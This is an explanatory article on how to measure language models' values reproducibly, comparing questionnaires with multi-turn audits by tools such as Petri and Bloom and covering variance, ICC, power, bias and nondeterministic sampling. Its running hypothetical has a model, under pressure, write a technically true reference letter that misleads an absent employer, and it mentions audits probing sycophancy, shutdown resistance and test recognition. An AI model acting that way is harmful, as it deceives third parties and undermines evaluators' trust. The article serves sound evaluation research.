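# Reproducibility, cost and statistical power when a language model's values are probed in conversation

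## Two ways to measure a model's values, and what it means to repeat a measurement

Researchers use "values" to mean the priorities that show in a large language model's replies, such as how much weight it gives honesty when a lie would help the user. AI developers measure these priorities before they release a model, and outside researchers measure them to compare models. One way to measure them is a questionnaire, in which the model answers a fixed set of value questions with fixed wording by giving a rating or making a choice. The other is an interactive probe, in which a second model plays the user in a conversation of many turns, adapting to each reply as it tries to draw out the first model's values. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it.

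A questionnaire is cheap and easy to repeat. A conversation uses far more tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) and goes differently each time, but it can bring out behavior that a rating question misses. Readers of a score from such a conversation need to know how much the score would change if the researchers repeated the measurement, which depends on what counts as repeating it.

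### Honesty towards a third party, measured twice

One example of a value is honesty towards someone who is absent. The World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs, has an item close to it. Interviewers asked people how far "lying in your own interest" can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). IHSN's *Justifiable* (2021), a catalogue entry for the item, lists 22,125 valid answers from the survey's second wave, and 51.9% of them are 1. A version for the present case might ask how far a person can justify "writing a reference letter that gives an employer a false impression of a friend", on the same scale.

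Giving a model such an item is simple. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models the items of 45 questionnaires written for humans. Each request contained a single item, its response scale and the questionnaire's original instructions, and the model had to return one integer. To measure values in particular, researchers often use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, as *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) does. It contains 40 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how much they resemble each person on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings add up to scores on ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

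Suppose the model returns a 2 for the reference-letter item, close to "never".

Now suppose a user who manages an office tells the same model that Tom, a bookkeeper she dismissed for altering expense claims, wants a reference. She asks for a warm letter that calls him scrupulous with money. The model declines to write that and offers to describe his punctuality instead. She answers that Tom has children to feed and that everybody inflates references. The model is sympathetic but still declines. Then she asks for a letter in which every sentence is true but which leaves the reader sure that Tom can be trusted with a company's accounts. The model writes a convincing letter that will mislead the new employer, who never appears in the conversation.

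The rating and the letter do not strictly contradict each other. The item concerns conduct in general, while the model wrote the letter in response to a particular request, after some pressure. A model may also rate lying as almost never justifiable without treating a set of true sentences as a lie. But a researcher who had seen only the rating of 2 would have predicted the wrong letter.

Real models show this kind of split. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented models with the same situations as ratings, forced choices between two responses, and open questions. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight comparisons when it had to choose between pairs. Its own free answer was mostly about legal options and safety. Chetvergov and colleagues keep the three kinds of answer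 separate because an average would hide which task produced which shift.

Some designs combine features of both methods. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 40 questionnaire answers from each of ten models, then 1,440 answers from each to questions that set values against one another, with a judge model scoring the text. This design uses prepared questions, as a questionnaire does, and a judge, as an interactive probe does.

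### From seed instruction to score

The conversation about Tom needs three models. The target is the model whose values the researcher wants to measure. The auditor plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario calls for, such as an email program. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it against a rubric, a written description of what each score means. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Petri, an open-source program that connects the three. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI.

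Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit runs. The researcher begins with a seed instruction, a written brief for the auditor. Here the researcher could ask the auditor to play an office manager who wants a reference letter that hides a bookkeeper's dismissal, and to find out whether the target will help mislead the new employer. From this brief, the auditor plans the scenario. It writes a system message for the target (the standing instructions that a model receives before any user speaks), declares any tools the scenario needs, and writes the first user message. No code runs behind the tools, so the auditor makes up their results.

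The target then writes its first reply. It has received only the system message, the user's message and the list of tools, not the seed instruction or the auditor's plan. The auditor reads the reply and prepares the next user message or tool result, and the target replies again. This repeats until the auditor closes the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 turns by default.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, which erases what followed from the target's context but not from the auditor's. If the target refused to call Tom scrupulous, the auditor can go back to the opening and try the letter of true sentences first. Rollback makes the auditor better at finding a weak spot, but ordinary users can't retry this way. A score from an audit with many rollbacks is therefore closer to a measure of whether this auditor could get the behaviour at all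 than of how the target treats an ordinary user.

At the end, the judge receives the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, with its messages numbered. It scores each dimension in the rubric from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites particular messages. In Meridian Labs' worked example, a user at the start of a manic episode wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. A typical judgment is a 6 for sycophancy, because the target helped with logistics once the auditor softened the story, and a 4 for concerning behaviour.

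Some of the judge's scores assess the audit itself, covering whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, whether the conversation became repetitive, how realistic the set-up looked and whether the target showed signs of recognising a test. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises researchers to look at these scores first, because a high deception score from a botched scenario is noise.

### Petri for exploring, Bloom for counting

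Petri is for finding out what a model might do. In the first public trial, Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, covering behaviors from flattery to resisting shutdown, and described the scores as coarse. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when the scores were combined with a careful reading of the transcripts. The library has since grown to more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

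A second tool, Bloom, measures one behaviour that the researcher has already picked. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. In this case the researcher would start from a description such as "helping a user to mislead an absent third party" and any example transcripts.

1. Understanding. A model reads the description and the examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it tends to come about and why it matters.
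2. Ideation. A model invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out: Tom's letter, a seller's note about a used car, a landlord's statement to a bank. Each comes with a simulated user, a system prompt for the target and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout. An auditor plays out the scenarios in parallel. A conversation stops when the behaviour has appeared or the turn limit has arrived.
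4. Judgment. A judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour, and a further model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at or above a threshold. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold at 7 out of 10, so if 20 out of 100 conversations score 7 or more, the rate is 20%. Their published comparison covered 16 models and four behaviours. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour on each model, 19,200 conversations in total.

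Applying a threshold to scores discards information, which is sometimes desirable. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 have the same average as 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which is 3.6, but the elicitation rate is 20% for the first list and zero for the second. Bloom reports both the rate, which is more useful for studying rare but serious deception, and the average, which is more useful for studying a mild general tendency.

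The original Bloom leaves out rollback and lets conversations run naturally. A newer version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, is built on Petri and offers rollback as an option that is off by default, with a limit of 15 turns. The two tools' documentation uses the word "seed" differently. In Petri it means the seed instruction for one scenario, while in Bloom it can mean the whole configuration file, from the description of the behaviour to the choice of models. Neither is a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator.

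### What counts as doing it again

A researcher who calls a result reproducible may mean that rerunning the test produced the same text, that new runs gave similar scores, or that someone else's test led to the same conclusion. The two methods differ in how well they provide each kind of reproducibility.

A repeated measurement is an exact replay if it returns the same text, word for word. With a questionnaire, the input is easy to repeat because the wording never changes. The answer may still vary, because models normally pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Chetvergov and colleagues set the temperature to zero, drew one answer per request and stored every prompt and output. Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately left it at 1.0 to allow random variation.

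In an interactive probe even the input varies, because the auditor writes it afresh each time, so an exact replay needs a recording. Petri can store and reuse the responses of all its models, an option that Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* lists as off by default. A researcher can also give a stored transcript to a different judge without running the auditor or the target again. This helps in comparing judges on identical material or checking a published calculation, but it adds no information about the target, because replaying Tom's conversation a hundred times still gives the researcher only one conversation. For single-turn tests, Bloom lets the researcher fix the exact wording of the system prompt and the user's message, which makes the test close to a questionnaire with free-text answers.

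A rerun is a fresh conversation from the same scenario with every setting unchanged. These settings, which together make up the instrument, are the scenarios, the rubric, the auditor, the judge, the turn limit, the sampling settings such as temperature, and the number of reruns. Both methods allow reruns. *Teaching Values to Machines* repeats each prompt 100 times, which is practical when the answer is a single digit. Petri's term for reruns is epochs, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* shows how to request, for example, five conversations per scenario. The program averages the five scores unless the researcher chooses another method, such as keeping the highest. The highest score can only stay the same or rise with more reruns, so two studies that report it are comparable only if they used the same number of reruns.

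Gupta and colleagues point out that running Bloom twice from one configuration file can produce different scenarios as well as different conversations. When the scenarios differ, the second run is, on the definition above, a second instrument built to the same plan, and the spread between the two runs reflects chance variation in both the scenarios and the conversations. The newer version saves its scenarios as files, and Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* notes that researchers can keep them unchanged for later evaluations. If they also keep the other settings fixed, running Bloom again is a rerun in the strict sense.

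Replication, the most demanding kind of repetition, means reaching the same conclusion with a different auditor, judge or set of scenarios. If one auditor model finds that target A deceives third parties more than target B does, and another finds the reverse, the first finding depended partly on the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target through 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, and three different judges scored each of the 362 resulting transcripts, for 1,086 scores per target. This design can show whether a ranking of targets stays the same when the auditor or judge changes. But it includes no reruns, since each auditor ran each scenario only once per target. If the two auditors got different results on a single scenario, the data could not show whether the cause was a difference between the auditors or chance variation between conversations.

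Questionnaire results can also be replicated by rewording an item, changing the response scale, or using a second questionnaire about the same value. Chetvergov and colleagues include a limited form of replication in their forced choices. They present every pair in both orders and call a choice stable only if the model picks the same option each time.

A comparison, such as "model A deceives more often than model B", is more likely to replicate than an absolute score. We shouldn't expect a second instrument to return the same 3.4 out of 10 because, as Anthropic remarks, the absolute level depends on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly bring the behaviour out, which is largely arbitrary.

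### Variance, standard error, ICC and power

Four statistical terms do most of the work in deciding whether a difference between scores means anything. The numbers below are invented.

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. Suppose five reruns of Tom's scenario score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, where a higher score means more deception. The mean is 4. The distances from the mean are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 22, of which 16 comes from the conversation that scored 8. Dividing 22 by 4, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 5.5. Using 4 instead of 5 corrects for having taken the mean from the same five scores. The square root of the variance, about 2.3, is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in points on the judge's scale.

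The standard error of the mean is how far a sample's mean typically lies from the value that endless repetition would give. For independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. In this case it is 2.3 divided by the square root of 5, or about 1.05, so the mean of 4 could easily have come out as 3 or 5. Twenty reruns with the same spread would reduce the standard error to about 0.52, because halving it takes four times as many conversations. These figures apply only to Tom's scenario, and rerunning it any number of times would not show how the target handles the used car.

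The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between reruns of the same scenario. If the scenarios' long-run averages have a variance of 6 and reruns within a scenario have a variance of 2, the ICC is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. At that level, a second conversation about Tom mostly repeats what the first one showed, and the researcher learns more from a new scenario. At an ICC of 0.1, most of the variance is chance variation between reruns, and a rerun is almost as informative as a new scenario. The ICC depends on the set of scenarios as well as the target. Replacing a varied set with twenty near-copies of the reference letter scenario would lower the ICC even if the target stayed the same.

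Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. Suppose target A has a true elicitation rate of 20% and target B has one of 30%, and a researcher holds 100 conversations with each, every conversation from a different scenario. With the usual test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists, the power is about 37%. With 300 conversations per target, it rises to about 81%, just above the 80% that researchers usually aim for.

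## How repeatable questionnaires are, and what their repeatability leaves out

A model that rated the misleading reference letter 2 out of 10 on Monday will probably give it a 2, or something close, on Tuesday. Several studies from 2026 measured this chance variation between runs and found it to be a minor problem for most models. The bigger problems are that a harmless change to the question can change the answer, and that the answer may reveal little about what the model does when an office manager asks for the letter.

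### Agreement between repeated administrations

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing borderline requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times at temperature 1.0, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras derived five scales from the 240 items that used five-point agreement ratings: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), boldness and verbosity.

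To check repeatability, Contreras scored each model once from runs 1 to 15 and again from runs 16 to 30, then correlated the two sets of scores across the 25 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both halves spaced the models the same way. The five correlations ranged from 0.965 for deference to 0.994 for verbosity. Deference probably had the lowest correlation because every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on it, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the real differences between models are small.

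These figures describe averages over many runs and items, and single answers are much less steady. In the 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues gave to 50 models, three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of pairs. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale, and the models' averages over those items correlated at 0.915 between the two appearances.

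*Value Entanglement* (2026) found a similar contrast. Models rated items from −10 to 10, and repeated ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of about 2.4, partly because the other items in the batch changed each time. Yet the item averages were almost perfectly reliable, with a median reliability of 1.00 for morality and 0.96 for economic value.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, used the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. They gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, 157 items in all, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The ICC, calculated across items rather than scenarios, was high for most models in both languages. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less consistent but still substantially repeatable. The answers also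 differed enough between models that a classifier trained on four of the runs could identify which model had produced the fifth in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 11% by guessing.

Two features of this design raise the ICC. First, the questionnaires range from kindness to sadism, so the items differ enormously and most of the variance will be between them even if a model's answers are fairly noisy. Second, Shao and colleagues resubmitted any refused or unusable answer, up to five attempts in total, and computed the ICC only from items with a valid answer in all five administrations. Even after the retries, 13.3% of answers were missing, including 37.8% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2.

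Repeatability also depends on the model and the format. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) used Q-sorts, in which the respondent arranges a set of statements in a ranked grid. Repeated sorts by Qwen3-32B correlated at 1.000, but those by GPT-5.1 at only 0.473, even at temperature zero. DeepSeek-V3's sorts correlated more strongly at a temperature of 0.7 (0.773) than at zero (0.599).

Repeatability varies about as widely when models play human survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models act out the same panel of 30 people 20 times and reported ICCs from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87. Twenty-three of the models matched or exceeded 0.78, the published figure for real people. These ICCs measure how consistently a model plays a character, which may differ from how consistently it answers as itself.

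### Why a one-token answer varies so little

A questionnaire answer is usually a single token, such as the digit 2. Suppose a model answers 2 80% of the time and 3 the other 20%. Its average answer is 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Thirty runs reduce the standard error to 0.07, and averaging 20 such items reduces it to less than 0.02. Even a model that chose at random between the two ends of a five-point scale would have a standard deviation of only 2. Each item also starts from an empty conversation, so a stray 3 has no effect on the next answer, whereas a chance difference in an early reply of an interactive probe can change everything that follows.

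With a single token, the researcher may not need to resample at all. Before a model produces the digit, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities. The researcher rescales the probabilities of the valid answers so that they add up to 1, multiplies each answer by its probability and adds up the results:

expected score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

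For the model above, one request gives the exact average of 2.2, which thirty samples only approximate. Contreras could do this for seven of the 25 models, and the results correlated with the thirty-run averages at 0.999.

The method also picks up rare answers that a few samples would often miss. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculate that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7.

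Many providers don't return token probabilities. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of the final digit depends on that particular reasoning, so one request no longer covers all the variation. The researcher also has to look up the right token. Shen and colleagues found that some models give a higher probability to "A" with a space in front of it, which is a different token from "A" alone, and that reading the wrong one could change more than half of the final answers.

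Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute, because the model in the example would then return 2 every time. That would look perfectly repeatable but hide the fact that the model would otherwise answer 3 about one time in five.

### When the wording, the order or the language changes

All of this concerns asking exactly the same question again. A questionnaire should also give the same result when a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, counts both properties as reliability. That makes sense, because the researcher could have chosen many other wordings that would have worked equally well. However, rerunning the same question more times helps only with consistency across exact repeats.

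Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured separately how often eight models repeated a choice when given the same prompt again and how often they kept it across different stories. In the part about values, each prompt named two of Schwartz's ten values, a professional field, a level of severity and a time frame. The model, at temperature zero, wrote a dilemma that fitted these conditions and then chose a side. Lee repeated a subset of the prompts three to four weeks later, and across the whole benchmark the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee also ran five variants of each set of conditions, each with a newly written story, and all five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

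The gap is smaller than it looks, because five choices are less likely to all match than two. If the model leaned equally strongly to one side in every case, those percentages would correspond to any two variants agreeing about 81% to 87% of the time. Changing the story still affects the model's choice more than waiting a month does, but the difference is roughly ten percentage points rather than thirty.

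Smaller changes can do more harm. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then altered them in three ways:

- They reworded the items while keeping the meaning. Most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who answered both versions for comparison.
- They replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers.
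- They reversed the order of the answer options. Here consistency fell sharply for most models. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism one, which is about what random answering would give.

A model that favours a particular answer position or label can give the same wrong answer every time, so reversing the options will reveal the bias but repeating the question won't.

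Shen and colleagues asked whether reading the answer differently would help. They took 206 questions from the World Values Survey and compared three methods on open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The first read the probability of the option's label, the second scored the complete answer ("A. Strongly agree"), and the third sampled ten written answers. They varied the prompt with a plain instruction, an opening already written for the model ("Certainly! I would select option"), and an unrelated worked example. They also reversed the labels and replaced the letters with numbers.

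All three methods were sensitive to these changes. Scoring the complete answer was the most stable on average, and larger models were more stable than small ones. Models whose answers changed with the prompt also tended to change their answers with the labels, with a correlation of 0.90 for the label method and 0.93 for written answers. The models are old, and the trend with size suggests that current ones would be more stable. They may still be sensitive to labels, since Lin cites work in which moral judgments shifted substantially when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

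Results also depend on the questionnaire's language. Shao and colleagues found higher scores in Chinese than in English for the moral importance of purity, loyalty and authority, and lower scores for fairness. The share of questions answered changed even more, with Kimi-K2 leaving 34% of items unanswered in English but only 6% in Chinese.

As with interactive probes, comparisons between models tend to be more stable than absolute scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options that represent opposite cultural values. They varied the topic and the role the model played, and also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

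Researchers who want a dependable score should use their requests on varied versions of the question rather than on many repeats of one version. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which the share of variance in scores that reflected real differences between the things measured was 0.347 with 1 repeat and only 0.365 with 20. For a question with two options, presenting both orders only doubles the number of requests. Of the 14 earlier instruments that Didenko and colleagues reviewed, only three came with statistics on whether their measurements were stable.

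### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire could pass all these tests and still predict the model's behaviour poorly. Contreras checked this with 20 ordinary user requests that invited the behaviours the five scales measure without requiring them. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

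The questionnaire did not reliably predict how human raters saw the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-description and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although its interval also included zero.

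Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship. Contreras estimated that, given the reliability of the two measures, a perfect underlying match would have produced correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. After correcting for unreliability, the correlations on four of the five scales were still only between −0.18 and 0.26. The human ratings contained a usable signal, because they agreed with the judge models at 0.51 on average. The main weakness is the number of models. Contreras estimates that an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would require about 50 models, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship on any single scale.

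On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference barely reached significance in a single test. If it holds up, a researcher who checks a questionnaire against an interactive probe scored by these judges may find agreement that human readers of the same transcripts would not confirm.

Questionnaires designed for humans do no better. Jung and colleagues compared the sexism scores of 16 models with how often the models used gender-stereotyped words in reference letters for male and female candidates. They also compared racism scores with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. Both correlations were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled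 women's letters with words about warmth and community. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. Counting words is a crude measure of sexism, but that alone probably would not turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) make the comparison closest to the reference-letter case in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each, the model first marked whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, then wrote the advice as a separate task. A judge model labelled the values in the written advice in the same way.

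Rakshit and colleagues measured the match with an F1 score, which combines how many labels the comparison gets right with how many it misses. They averaged it over the three labels, and a perfect match scores 1. On a common set of 500 situations, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, against roughly 0.30 for random labels. Three of the four scored lower when asked to reason step by step before answering. In a test of GPT-4o-mini, the stated values themselves were 92% consistent across different prompts.

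These scores probably exaggerate the gap. When the advice didn't touch on a value, the researchers counted the advice as neutral on that value, so a model that endorsed eight values and wrote about three would lose marks for the other five. The judge's labels also agreed only imperfectly with those of human annotators, scoring about 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, two of the values that GPT-4o endorsed often, benevolence and self-direction, matched its advice hardly better than random labels did.

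Other comparisons also found weak correlations. Shen and colleagues found correlations of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between models' survey answers and the models' ratings of concrete actions. Didenko and colleagues note that in Chetvergov and colleagues' data, the median correlation between a model's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

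The most favourable evidence comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They suspected that earlier studies had asked questions that were too general. In people too, broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a particular intention predict them much better, with correlations of around 0.47. The researchers therefore wrote items about the exact behaviour they would test, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a card game.

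The study tested 11 models on four tasks. The honesty task measured whether a model's stated confidence was accurate and whether the model revised it sensibly. The sycophancy task measured whether the model went along with a group, the card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association task measured implicit bias. Each model was tested under about 54 combinations of settings, including the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt. The correlations show whether a model behaved differently in the settings where it had reported a different attitude or intention.

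With the questions and the task in one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. General personality items managed no more than 0.07 on the same tasks. The picture changed when the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour itself |
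|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement matched its behaviour in the other under the same settings. For sycophancy there was no match, so no measurement in one conversation could have predicted the behaviour in another. The correlation of 0.47 seems to have arisen because the model could see its own answers and acted in line with them, which complicates any design that puts a questionnaire and a conversation together. Honesty kept most of its correlation. On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to be fair reliably produced more stereotyped associations. When the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive relationship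 across separate conversations.

This result doesn't contradict the one from Contreras, because Kocielnik and colleagues looked at changes within one model, while Contreras looked at differences between models, which matter more to someone choosing between two of them. A general honesty score isn't enough to infer that one model will deceive fewer employers than another. An item that describes the situation closely has a better chance of predicting this. For Tom's letter, that would mean asking whether the model would write a set of true sentences that leaves an employer with a false impression.

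### Bias and variance

A standard formula shows how to weigh a steady measurement that may be off target against a noisy one that may be on target. Let the error be the difference between a score and the true value. Bias is the average error over endless repetitions, and variance is the square of the standard error. Then:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each error is the difference between the score and the method's long-run average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. Over many repetitions the first part averages zero and the second stays constant, so the cross term averages zero, leaving only the two squares.

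Suppose a model would help mislead the employer in 30% of real requests like the one about Tom. A questionnaire whose results are converted to the same percentage scale has a standard error of 1 point but underestimates the rate by 10 points on average, so it typically gives a result between 19% and 21%. An interactive probe with no bias and a standard error of 6 points typically gives one between 24% and 36%.

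The mean squared error is 10² + 1² = 101 for the questionnaire and 0² + 6² = 36 for the probe. The square roots give typical errors of about 10 and 6 percentage points. If each were run once, the probe would be closer to the truth about nine times out of ten. Yet the questionnaire would look far more trustworthy in a report because its 95% confidence interval is narrow, about 18 to 22, even though the interval excludes the right answer.

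A larger budget reduces the probe's mean squared error much more than the questionnaire's. A hundred times as many reruns would lower the questionnaire's standard error to 0.1, but its mean squared error would fall only from 101 to 100.01. Four times as many independent conversations would halve the probe's standard error and cut its mean squared error from 36 to 9.

With the same standard errors, the questionnaire is the better method if its bias is below about 5.9 points. But researchers usually don't know the bias of either method. To measure it, they would need the true rate across real requests, and if they had that, they wouldn't need the questionnaire.

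A conversation can be biased too. The auditor may push harder than real users do, the target may recognise the test, or the judge may reward the wrong thing. The verbosity ratings from Contreras's judges had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters. If the probe in the example had a bias of 8 points, its mean squared error would be 8² + 6² = 100, almost the same as the questionnaire's, and the probe would cost much more.

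A biased questionnaire can still compare two models accurately if it understates both by the same 10 points, because the bias cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The difference then has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 8.5 for the probe. But if the questionnaire understates one model by 10 points and the other by 4, the researcher will measure a 6-point difference between two identical models, more than four standard errors from zero. The stable rankings in *GYROval* suggest that changes of topic or language shift most models in roughly the same direction. The near-zero correlations in Contreras's study suggest that the gap between self-description and behaviour varies widely between models, a bias that subtraction doesn't remove.

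## Where randomness enters, and what fixing a random seed can and cannot do

Much of the variance in an interactive probe arises because language models write one token at a time, usually choosing each by a random draw. The auditor, the target and the judge together make thousands of these draws per conversation. Fixing the random seed repeats the draws, but reproducing the conversation about Tom exactly also requires control of the hardware and software. Even then, repeating the same conversation doesn't show how much the scores vary.

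### How a model picks one token

Suppose the target is writing Tom's reference and has got as far as "In four years Tom was always". It now computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Say that only three have a real chance: "punctual" with a score of 2.0, "reliable" with 1.5 and "honest" with 0.5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

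pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which favours the leading token:

| Temperature | "punctual" | "reliable" | "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

The computer then takes a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.55 gives "punctual", one between 0.55 and 0.88 gives "reliable", and anything higher gives "honest". If the number is 0.62, the model writes that Tom is reliable. Two other settings can shorten the list of candidates before the draw. top_k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. The computer adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes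 new scores for the next one.

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

Fixing the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this fully determines the output if the model's weights, the input text, the sampling procedure and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same. The numerical details usually vary when a commercial provider runs the model.

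### Why identical requests differ at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Each token score is the result of a huge number of additions, so doing them in a different order can change the score slightly.

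*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model's output can vary with how busy the server is. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger when more requests arrive. To keep all the cores of the graphics processor (GPU) working, the software splits long sums differently for small batches than for large ones, which can change the result slightly. The target's reply to the office manager can therefore change when other users send more requests, although nothing in those requests reaches the target. People often blame the GPU's cores instead, because they work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time.

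The order of the sums can also depend on how the server splits a long text, and on whether it processes the earlier part again or reuses cached results. This matters for conversations because each turn sends the whole history back to the model.

To see how often the text changes, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

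The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention routine cut the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds.

Rounding is more likely to change a token when the leading candidates have similar probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times in each of many configurations, alongside varying other prompts, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The difference comes from softmax, which converts the model's scores into probabilities, because the scores were equally noisy everywhere. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's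 probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The variation grew with batch size but was about the same for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU at a time, so large commercial models, which run on many GPUs at once, may vary more.

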